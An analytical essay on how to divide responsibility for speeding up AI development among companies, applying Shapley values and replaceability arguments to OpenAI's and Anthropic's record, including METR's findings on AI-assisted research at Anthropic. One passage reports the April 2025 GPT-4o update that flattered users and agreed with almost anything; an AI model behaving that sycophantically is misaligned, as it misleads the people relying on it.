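A company's marginal contribution is the difference it makes given all the others. For O it is 17 − 10 = 7 months, for A it is 17 − 13 = 4, and for S it is 17 − 16 = 1. These add up to 12, so the other five months are not attributed to any company. O can truthfully say that A would have supplied them anyway, and A can say the same about O.

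This is the right figure for someone who can change one company's behaviour and nothing else. It also doesn't penalise good conduct. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares ways of dividing blame among agents that share a goal and fall short of the best joint result. It proves that under marginal contribution, an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that improves the result, as long as the others don't change theirs.

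The missing months are a serious problem for assigning blame. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that each of them therefore has a marginal contribution of zero, even though they both invented calculus.

The order-of-arrival rule divides up the whole increase by adding the companies in the order in which they started and assigning each one the increase it brought. If O came first, then A, then S, they get 12, 4 and 1 months. Pioneers do seem to deserve extra responsibility, because they take a step that nobody else has taken yet. But if A had started first, it would have got 9 months and O would have got 7, even if both had done exactly the same work. The rule also favours those who wait. Sempere describes a donor who lets someone else give first so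 that she can claim all the benefit of completing the project. With harm, a company gains by arriving late, because the rule assigns the overlapping months to its predecessor.

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the companies could have joined. Three companies can join in six orders.

| Order | O | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, A, S | 12 | 4 | 1 |
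| O, S, A | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| S, O, A | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| A, O, S | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| A, S, O | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| S, A, O | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 9.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

The averages add up to 17. O and A each take half of the five months that either could have supplied. For any number of companies n, the Shapley value of company i is:

φ(i) = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

Here v(C) is the acceleration from a group of companies C, |C| is the number of companies in the group, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the companies in C arrive before i.

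*MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining how groups of AI agents behave, lists four properties of the Shapley value:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Equal contributors get equal shares.
- Anyone who never changes the result gets nothing.
- If we add two separate effects together, each contributor's shares of them add up too.

Sempere argues for the Shapley value because it is the only formula that has all of these properties. Anyone who rejects it therefore has to reject at least one of the properties.

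Even with this rule, we have to choose a comparison world. In *MACIE*, agents outside the group C still act, but they follow a baseline policy instead of the one they learned. For AI companies, we would have to decide whether an absent company never existed or existed but stayed behind the frontier. That choice would change the numbers in the first table.

| Rule | O | A | S | Total | O's months divided by A's |
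|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 1.75 |
| Order of arrival, O first | 12 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 3.00 |
| Order of arrival, A first | 7 | 9 | 1 | 17 | 0.78 |
| Shapley value | 9.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 17 | 1.46 |

So, depending on the rule, O contributed either three times as much as A or less than A, even though everyone agrees on what happened. S gets one month under every rule because its contribution doesn't overlap with anyone else's.

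### What can go wrong with a Shapley value

To calculate the Shapley value, we need to know what A would have done in a world without O. That world is hard to imagine for the real companies, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If we rule out the orders in which A comes before O, the averages are 12, 4 and 1, the same as when we divide responsibility by order of arrival. A critic of OpenAI could reasonably insist on ruling out those orders.

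The result also depends on which parties we count as separate contributors. Sempere shows this with a vaccination campaign in which the government counts either as one body or as ten. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose O can do nothing without a particular investor, and we count that investor separately. O and the investor then get 4.3 months each, while A gets 7.3 and ranks first. If A also depends on one investor and we split both companies in the same way, O gets 4.75 and A gets 3.25, which restores the old ratio. Whether or not we count investors separately, we have to treat every company the same way.

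Triantafyllou and colleagues found another weakness. An agent can change its behaviour in a way that improves the joint result and still get a higher Shapley value. In the invented example, suppose A holds back while O is around but prepares to take O's place if O fails. A now adds three months of acceleration alongside O instead of four, but would add 11 on its own instead of nine. The total falls from 17 months to 16, but A gets more blame because its Shapley value, which includes what it would have done without O, rises from 6.5 to 7.

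There is also the labour of estimating so many worlds. Three companies form seven possible groups, but ten form 1,023.

A different assumption about competition would change all of these figures. The first table treats O and A as substitutes. If they also speed each other up, as the race models predict under some conditions, they might together add 26 months, or 27 with S. The marginal contributions are then 17 months for O, 14 for A and 1 for S, which add up to 32, five months more than the actual acceleration. Order of arrival gives 12, 14 and 1, putting A ahead of O because A's arrival started the race. The Shapley values are 14.5, 11.5 and 1. Before we choose a rule, we should find out whether the companies mostly replaced each other's work or mostly led each other to do more.

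### "Someone else would have done it"

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon afterwards. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives a strong version of the defence based on it. A graduate called Sophie considers becoming an engineer at a petrochemical company and giving much of her salary to charity. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it, so she makes climate change worse only if she causes more carbon dioxide emissions than her replacement would. If she causes fewer, even the people she supposedly harms are better off because she took the job.

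The defence works best when many capable people are waiting for a fixed number of places. It also works for some acts by AI companies. If three companies know how to build a feature and all plan to release it this month, the first to release it brings it forward by a few weeks at most.

Starting a company is different from taking a job, though. When Sophie takes the job, the petrochemical company still has one engineer in that post, but when A's founders start a company, O stays open and gains a competitor. In the example, the founders add four months even after we allow for everything O would have done anyway. A careful company can use MacAskill's argument only if it shows that it took work away from a careless one.

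80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, once used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Replaceability only makes a person's true effect smaller than it looks, and if the harm is large, even half of it is still large. The employer may also fail to fill the post, or the top candidate may be much better than the next one and so do more harm if the work is harmful.

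Talent for frontier research is scarce, so both problems apply to AI companies. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* says that a person whom nobody else can yet replace has their full effect until the employer could have recruited someone else.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that one person's choice of job sets off a chain of replacements. If a researcher takes a job at O, the runner-up may go to A, and the person who would have worked at A may go to S. The industry has then gained a researcher, even though O's staff barely changes.

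The defence that "it would have happened anyway" is also weak for first demonstrations, because rivals may start work only after seeing one. If they do, their work doesn't show that the demonstration would have happened anyway. We need evidence of what they were doing before it.

A small chance of a long delay also raises the expected delay more than people tend to assume. Suppose that if O had not demonstrated a method, there was a 70% chance that a rival would have done so six months later and a 30% chance that a rival would have done so three years later. Someone else would then probably have demonstrated it within six months, but the expected delay is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 36 = 15 months.

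Some critics reply that the defence treats each company's exit as the last change that will ever happen. If A closes, they argue, only O is left to deal with, and stopping one leader is easier than stopping two. The example partly supports them. Closing O saves seven months while A exists, but 12 once A has closed. A's closure therefore saves four months directly and adds five to what closing O would save. These are the same five months that marginal contribution assigned to no one.

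It is less clear whether the next closure also becomes *easier*. O might hire A's researchers, take over its customers and become harder to stop. The argument is good if someone has a realistic plan for closing O as well. Otherwise, A's closure saves only the four months, or fewer if O absorbs A's staff.

Even where the defence holds, it concerns how much difference an act made, and some people think there is more to harm than that. 80,000 Hours notes that it is wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman would have done so. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues hold that a military drone harms refugees by bombing their camp, even if rebels would have killed everyone in it shortly afterwards.

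### Judging the policy

A fourth rule is to judge a company's policy instead of its single act. If O, A and S each race because someone else would, each is the "someone else" that the other two use as their excuse. The policy shortens the time to AGI by 17 months, and the rule gives no ratio between O and A because both followed it.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the example of a lake with 100 fishermen. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die. Individually, each fisherman is almost blameless, because he could not have saved the fish alone. But the group is clearly to blame, so Friedenberg and Halpern first work out the group's blame and then divide it among its members using the Shapley value.

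How much blame the group deserves depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate. The fishermen deserve a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but little if no two of them speak the same language. The White House Accord shows that six AI companies can coordinate on something, but nobody knows how hard it would be to get an agreement that limits speed, especially one that includes Chinese developers. A company that blames its rivals for the race should at least be able to show what it did to get such an agreement.

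The philosopher Derek Parfit at first supported judging acts together but later changed his mind. Petersson (2004) explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit had called it a mistake to think that only an act's own effects can make it right or wrong. Parfit relied mainly on cases where several acts overdetermine a harm, meaning that it would have happened without any one of them, as when two men shoot the same victim at the same moment.

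But Parfit withdrew the argument in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft. Suppose O and A can each race or stop. The best outcome is that both stop, the second best is that both race, and the worst is that only one stops, perhaps because the less careful company then wins. If both race, each has done the best it could given the other's choice, though together they could have done better. Someone deciding what to do should therefore predict what others will do and act on that. Parfit writes that asking "What if everyone did that?" is a poor substitute, because "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do".

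This is a good objection to stopping alone and hoping that others follow. It is a weaker defence of racing, because O's behaviour depends partly on what it expects A to do, and A can influence that. By Parfit's reasoning, two companies that each expect the other to aim for the best outcome should both stop. A company that tells everyone its rivals will never slow down makes it harder for companies to expect this of each other.

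### Which rule suits which decision

A researcher with a job offer, or a funder with a grant to make, should use marginal contribution, because OpenAI and Anthropic already exist and one more employee or investor can't change that. The same applies to an investor considering a new investment, such as Jaan Tallinn, who backed both DeepMind and Anthropic.

A Shapley value can mislead people here, though it works well when everyone is still deciding. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. By Shapley value, each gets 7.5 units from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so they choose the separate projects and produce 20 units in total. If they used marginal contribution instead, each would count all 15 units of the joint project as their own,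 so they would choose it and produce only 15 in total.

But suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project. Alice's $1,000 now produces 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. If she still counts her share of the joint project as 7.5, she will wrongly spend her money elsewhere. She has to treat Bob's payment as settled, which makes her Shapley value equal to her marginal contribution.

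For blame, the Shapley value is the better starting point, since a company still bears a share even if another would have done the same thing. Sempere considers three equally qualified people with nothing else to do who apply for a job that produces 100 units, and calculates a share of 75 for the employer and 8.33 for each applicant. By the same calculation, a company that creates a harmful job deserves far more blame than the engineer who takes it.

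Blame also depends on what people could have known. Parfit would judge people by what they had reason to believe when they acted, and notes that Hitler's parents were not to blame for having a child. So someone who blames O for 9.5 months should ask how many of those months its founders could have foreseen.

The policy rule applies to norms. If a professional body accepts "someone else would do it" from one company, it has to accept it from all of them, and the time lost is then 17 months instead of seven or four. A regulator with power over O, A and S should start from the same 17 months and subtract whatever foreign developers beyond the law's reach would supply.

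## What OpenAI added to the race

In the invented example, company O brought AI forward by 7 to 12 months, depending on the rule used. Nobody can fill in the same table for the real OpenAI, because nobody knows what Google and the others would have done without it. But there is some evidence from four episodes. OpenAI scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2019 and 2020, launched ChatGPT in November 2022, released the o1 reasoning model in September 2024, and planned enormous data centres in 2025 and 2026. For each, we can ask what changed, who reacted, and how soon someone else would have done the same.

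### Scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of writing. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models. OpenAI bet that transformers would keep improving if it made them much bigger. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In January 2020, OpenAI published "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable model before it.

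Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report, traces how long other developers took to catch up with GPT-3. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate attempt to match GPT-3, in May 2022. Cottier puts the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million, which Google could easily have paid, and Google and DeepMind also had the engineers and the data. He thinks they were slow because they didn't realise how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve with size. They could learn both things from OpenAI's papers.

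*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) estimates that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. This estimate is an average of three methods that gave very different results. The trend in computing power implied a date 25 months later, but only two months later after adjusting for the fact that the largest models usually run ahead of the trend. A researcher at another lab thought GPT-3 had pushed the field in its direction about a year early.

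Cottier makes two further guesses, each with a range of 1 to 18 months. The first is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months. The second is that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have found the scaling laws or built an equally good model after six months. These guesses are hard to reconcile, because DeepMind took seven months to produce Gopher even with GPT-3 as an example. If the example saved it six months, it would otherwise have taken about 13. Six months is more believable for the scaling laws alone, so a range of 6 to 13 months seems fairer for the second guess.

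There is good evidence that DeepMind was scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that the Gopher team had already begun doing so, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". But Irving had come from OpenAI in October 2019. According to the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, he brought a memo arguing for large language models and circulated it at DeepMind. So DeepMind would probably have built Gopher even if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret. Its early start is weaker evidence of what it would have done if OpenAI had never existed, because nobody would have brought it that memo.

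GPT-3 had a smaller effect on budgets. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, and that Google's leaders adopted the idea only after ChatGPT. Meta's researchers asked for similar resources and got little.

### Charging GPT-3 to the company or to the people

Many of the people behind GPT-3 now run Anthropic. Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and Daniela Amodei led the language project with him, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. Her brother Dario was research director, and his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao writes that Dario wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever backed him. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann,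 the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI with the Amodeis to found Anthropic.

Critics of OpenAI and critics of Anthropic will both list GPT-3 among the harms of the company they criticize. If GPT-3 brought the field forward by 10 months and both lists include all 10, the two companies together seem to have brought it forward by 20 months.

In a comparison of companies, the 10 months count towards OpenAI's contribution because it paid for GPT-3, published it and sold access to it. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so GPT-3 would have come out at the same time even if Anthropic had never been founded.

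If we compare people rather than companies, the founders of Anthropic get a share. If neither OpenAI nor this group could have built GPT-3 without the other, the Shapley value gives them five months each. If OpenAI could have managed four of the 10 months with its remaining staff, and the group could have done nothing without OpenAI's money and chips, OpenAI gets seven and the group gets three. We can't add these shares to the company's total because they divide the same 10 months.

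Anyone who moves the group's share to Anthropic has to treat other companies the same way. Sutskever's share would go to Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman worked on the chat interface before ChatGPT and later joined Anthropic and then Thinking Machines Lab, so part of the responsibility for ChatGPT would have to move with him. Blame would shift with every resignation. It is simpler to attribute past acts to the company that carried them out, and to use the founders' records as evidence about their judgement.

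### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT made an existing kind of model easy for anyone to use, so it did little to advance the state of the art. Its main effect was to show executives and investors how many people wanted to use such a model.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry. It had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *Anthropic vs OpenAI long-running feud shaping the future of AI*, a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later, on 30 November. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude earlier that year but had held it back for safety research.

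This account comes from four unnamed people, and March was only a date that OpenAI had considered. If they are right, the rumour brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. Both companies were necessary for that, since OpenAI would have waited without the rumour, and only OpenAI could launch its product. Measured by marginal contribution, each company is responsible for all three and a half months, which again counts them twice. The Shapley value would split them evenly, but OpenAI deserves more of the blame because it decided to rush while Anthropic was keeping its model out of public use.

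OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not know that it had launched. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. This makes OpenAI less to blame for the boom, but more to blame for launching without the knowledge of some of its safety staff.

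Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. Its management declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "upended the work of numerous groups", according to a New York Times passage quoted in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It later merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

Pichai has since said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" anyway (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He has an obvious reason to understate how far behind Google was. But he also said that Google's version still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google. This is consistent with Google having the technology but worrying more about its reputation than OpenAI did. Without ChatGPT, Google might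 have spent those months fixing its chatbot.

Investors reacted too. Funding for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and so on) grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so investors probably moved some of this money from other kinds of AI. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was among the largest deals, according to New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges*. If the total includes that deal in full, everyone else still raised almost five times what the whole sector had raised in 2022. ChatGPT was not the only cause, since image generators had excited investors before it and GPT-4 impressed them after it.

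If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT when it did, the boom would probably have started only a few months later, because OpenAI planned to launch a chat assistant with the stronger GPT-4, which would surely have attracted attention too. Without OpenAI, the boom might have started much later. Hao argues that before ChatGPT, no other company or investor was ready to invest heavily in scaling, even in Silicon Valley, and that Chinese investors also waited for proof that they could earn their money back. Google's leaders had not made such a commitment even though GPT-3 had been available for more than two years, which supports Hao's argument.

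### o1 and the reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching correct answers. By OpenAI's figures, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training recipe, but it did publish graphs showing that accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent on each problem. These results gave rivals reason to invest heavily in the approach.

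Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved Anthropic researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success, according to Daily Sabah. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and explained how it had trained the model, so OpenAI's secrecy did little to delay competitors.

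The gap of only four months between o1 and R1 suggests that DeepSeek had already been working on the idea. A paper on mathematics that it published in February 2024 confirms this, because it introduced the reinforcement learning method later used for R1. Researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind also published work on letting models use more computation when answering in August 2024, a month before o1. We can therefore see what OpenAI's rivals were doing before it demonstrated o1, which we can only partly do for GPT-3.

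However, news reports about a secret OpenAI reasoning project had circulated since November 2023, so some of the rivals' early work may not have been independent. Small experiments also take far fewer resources than a company-wide change of direction, and nobody knows when one of these groups would have persuaded its managers to make that change. Three to nine months is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, for how much o1 sped up the race.

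### The data centres

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced the Stargate Project, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. By November 2025, after further deals with chipmakers and cloud companies, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, several times OpenAI's revenue.

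OpenAI can only carry out these plans if investors and lenders keep paying for them. In December 2025 it was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Goldman. The headline total is therefore a poor measure of what the plans have added to the race. A better measure is the chips OpenAI has installed, plus any factories and power plants that suppliers built because they trusted its orders.

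Chipmakers can produce only a limited number of advanced chips in any one year, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all want them. If OpenAI had ordered fewer, most of those chips would have gone to its rivals. OpenAI's orders therefore give it a larger share of the industry's computing power but barely change the total that year. Over several years, large orders increase the total by giving chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand.

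OpenAI's least replaceable contribution was its willingness to order computing power so far ahead of its income. The big technology companies could pay for much of their building out of profits and had good reasons to build even without OpenAI. Anthropic has since made huge commitments of its own, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did so to keep up with OpenAI or because its customers wanted more computing power. No public evidence supports an estimate, in months, of how much this episode sped up the race.

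### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI has long argued that it is safer to release AI gradually. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that gradual release gives people and institutions time to understand each new system, and that a series of small changes is easier to cope with than one big one. Governments did pay more attention to AI after ChatGPT came out. Within a year, the United States had issued an executive order on AI and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. Both would probably have come later if the best chatbots had stayed inside a few laboratories.

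But this is an argument for small steps, and a company can take small steps on a later schedule. It also depends on one release not making the next one come sooner. ChatGPT brought in money and competitors, and new models now come out so often that governments have little time to understand any of them. ChatGPT's launch also fits the argument badly, because OpenAI rushed it in response to a rumour.

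OpenAI also says that early deployment reveals faults, which is true of faults that users can see. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good. Millions of users made the fault impossible to ignore, although listening to those few testers would have been enough. Public use is a much worse way to find a fault that appears only when a model becomes capable enough to do serious damage, because the damage may be done before anyone finds the fault.

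A less familiar argument is that building large models early reduces a "compute overhang". If nobody builds them for several years while chips get cheaper, the first company to try can make a sudden jump, and society gets no practice with the stages in between. Paul Christiano, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks in hindsight that this benefit was real, and guesses that it was worth more than all the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower.

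The argument that starting early makes progress more gradual is quite good for 2020. Several companies could have afforded to build something like GPT-3 but had not tried, so OpenAI was using some of the industry's unused capacity. By 2025 the leading developers were using nearly every advanced chip they could get. Stargate adds new chips instead of using idle ones, so if a pause in training left those chips unused, a later jump would be larger. Defenders can answer that today's progress is still more gradual than it would have been after a late start. That depends on how many of today's chips were built because of the AI boom, and nobody has a good estimate.

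The last part of the defence is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to To Vima, Dario Amodei believed he had contributed more to the charter than Brockman had.

OpenAI has never stood aside for another lab. It came closest in November 2023, just after its board fired Altman, when directors briefly spoke to Amodei about merging with Anthropic under his leadership. Daily Sabah reports that the idea infuriated many employees, and Altman was back within days. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 over the safety of its own models, but it did not hand the lead to a rival.

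Probably no rival has yet met the charter's condition. Defenders of the charter can point to this, but it also shows that the condition is too hard to meet. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. The rival must also be near to AGI *before* OpenAI is, so the promise doesn't apply when the two are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is under the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close. The charter therefore does very little to make the race less dangerous.

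### How much OpenAI added

The evidence is best for first demonstrations, the moments when OpenAI showed that something would work before others had committed to it.

| Episode | What it mainly changed | Likely head start over others | Biggest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Rivals' belief in scaling | 6 to 13 months | DeepMind's early start came partly from OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | Money and executives' priorities | 3 to 4 months, against OpenAI's own plan | How long the boom would have waited without OpenAI |
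| o1 | Rivals' belief in reasoning models | 3 to 9 months, a guess | How far rivals had got in private |
| Data centres | Future supply of chips | Unknown | How much others would have built |

The first three rows add up to about one to two years. The true figure could be lower, because cheaper chips would have helped a late field catch up, and because delaying a chatbot by a few months doesn't delay AGI by the same amount. It could be higher if Hao is right that nobody else would have paid for scaling until someone proved that it made money. The rows also make different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. The ChatGPT row assumes that OpenAI existed and kept to its plan, and its number would be larger if the comparison were with a world without OpenAI.

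Each of OpenAI's later improvements added much less. Google's records on Epoch AI's index lasted only a few weeks, and OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 just as quickly. When several companies know what to build and have the chips to build it, a new record means that level of capability arrives only weeks earlier.

GPT-4 was a bigger and better version of something OpenAI had already shown, yet rivals needed about nine months to a year to match it. Such an improvement is easy to replace only if rivals are already close behind. They were not in early 2023, but they are now, largely because of ChatGPT. Someone who joins OpenAI today will therefore probably speed up the race much less than a researcher who joined in 2019, unless they help it make a breakthrough comparable to GPT-3.

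## What Anthropic added to the race

OpenAI released GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so the case against Anthropic is mainly about what it has done with its own models since 2021. Anthropic trailed the leading labs for about three years. It now shares the lead, although some of its early supporters believed it would never try to.

### From following to leading

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

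In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic urged the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

| Date | Position | How we know |
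|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Unsure whether to do capability research | Zarkesh, who joined three years later |
| 2022 | Should not be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than others | Amodei, in a recorded podcast |
| October 2022 | Would release only second-best models | Disputed recollections |
| March 2023 | Did not want to speed up progress in capabilities | Anthropic's published views |
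| April 2023 | Planned a model ten times as capable as any then available | Leaked pitch to investors |
| May 2026 | Wanted democracies to lead by 12 to 24 months | Anthropic's policy paper |
| September 2026 | Wanted the whole industry to slow down | Amodei's essay |

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it held Claude back in 2022 and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The claim that it held a model back has some outside support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and identified an unreleased model from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic gave METR only a codename, so the model may not be the first Claude.

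People disagree about whether Anthropic also promised never to release the best model. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled getting a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. By Gwern's account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but wait for a rival to release something better before releasing its own.

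Some Anthropic employees remember it differently and say that staying behind was a general aim in those years but never a commitment. One had studied the company's strategy before joining and understood only that it would think carefully about when to release models.

Gwern wrote this down more than a year after the conversation, when Moskovitz's version was already public, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. But they are probably at least partly true, since both men had talked to Amodei directly and Anthropic's early releases fit what they remembered. Claude 2, for example, was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

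Anthropic told investors something different in a pitch that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. It said it needed a billion dollars over 18 months for its next model, and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The two accounts are compatible, because a company can train the best model without releasing it and sell a weaker one, but it is hard to believe that investors would have paid billions for a company that had promised to sell an inferior product.

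### Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, claimed that it outperformed its peers and promised frequent updates. Critics replied that Anthropic had either pushed the frontier or made a misleading announcement.

Claude 3 beat the published scores of the original GPT-4, then a year old, but only narrowly on most tests. Defenders pointed out that it did worse than an updated GPT-4 OpenAI had released in November 2023. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's leads in 2024 amounted to at most about a month of progress. Claude 3 therefore did little to advance the frontier, and any harm it did came mostly from giving OpenAI a close rival.

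Nobody has produced a record of Anthropic promising to stay behind other labs. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied the size of its models to its safety measures but did not forbid it to lead. Some defenders think this made its intentions clear. Critics answer that a company changing its mind about something so important should have said so plainly. Anthropic had a motive not to clear up the ambiguity, since the belief that it would not race helped it attract worried researchers and donors.

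On this evidence, Anthropic misled some of its supporters, perhaps unintentionally, but did not break a formal commitment. This matters more for cooperation than for how fast AI arrived, because any agreement to slow down will require companies to believe each other's promises, including vague ones about how they will behave once they are ahead.

### Claude as a programmer and researcher

Claude soon became popular with programmers, and the coding tool Cursor became one of Anthropic's largest customers. Building AI models involves writing software, so a model that writes good code can help build the next model. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

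METR tried to measure the effect inside Anthropic. It spent about 11 weeks there from August to October 2026, interviewing staff and studying data on unreleased models. Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR estimates that the overall rate for well-specified tasks is about twice what it was earlier, though it thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that models will soon contribute more on their own.

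These numbers may exaggerate the improvement, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details might be "a roadmap for others to go faster". Removing the evidence would reduce leaks, one of the five channels, but outsiders have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

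Outsiders could not have seen the whole change from public information. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress was steady except for a single jump with the model Claude Mythos.

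If we take 1.9 at face value, Anthropic made about 23 months of progress, at its old rate, in 12 months. That puts it 11 months ahead of its earlier trend, or between 6 and 22 months across the confidence interval. Those 11 months compare Anthropic with its own past, so they shouldn't be counted as its contribution to the race. A world without Anthropic would still have OpenAI, which was also using AI to do research.

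OpenAI kept up with Anthropic. In early June 2026 the best models from both companies scored about 162 on Epoch AI's index, and in late November they tied at about 174. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gain would take roughly ten months, but both companies made it in less than six. OpenAI might have gone just as fast alone, or each company might have sped up because the other did. We can't tell which from the scores.

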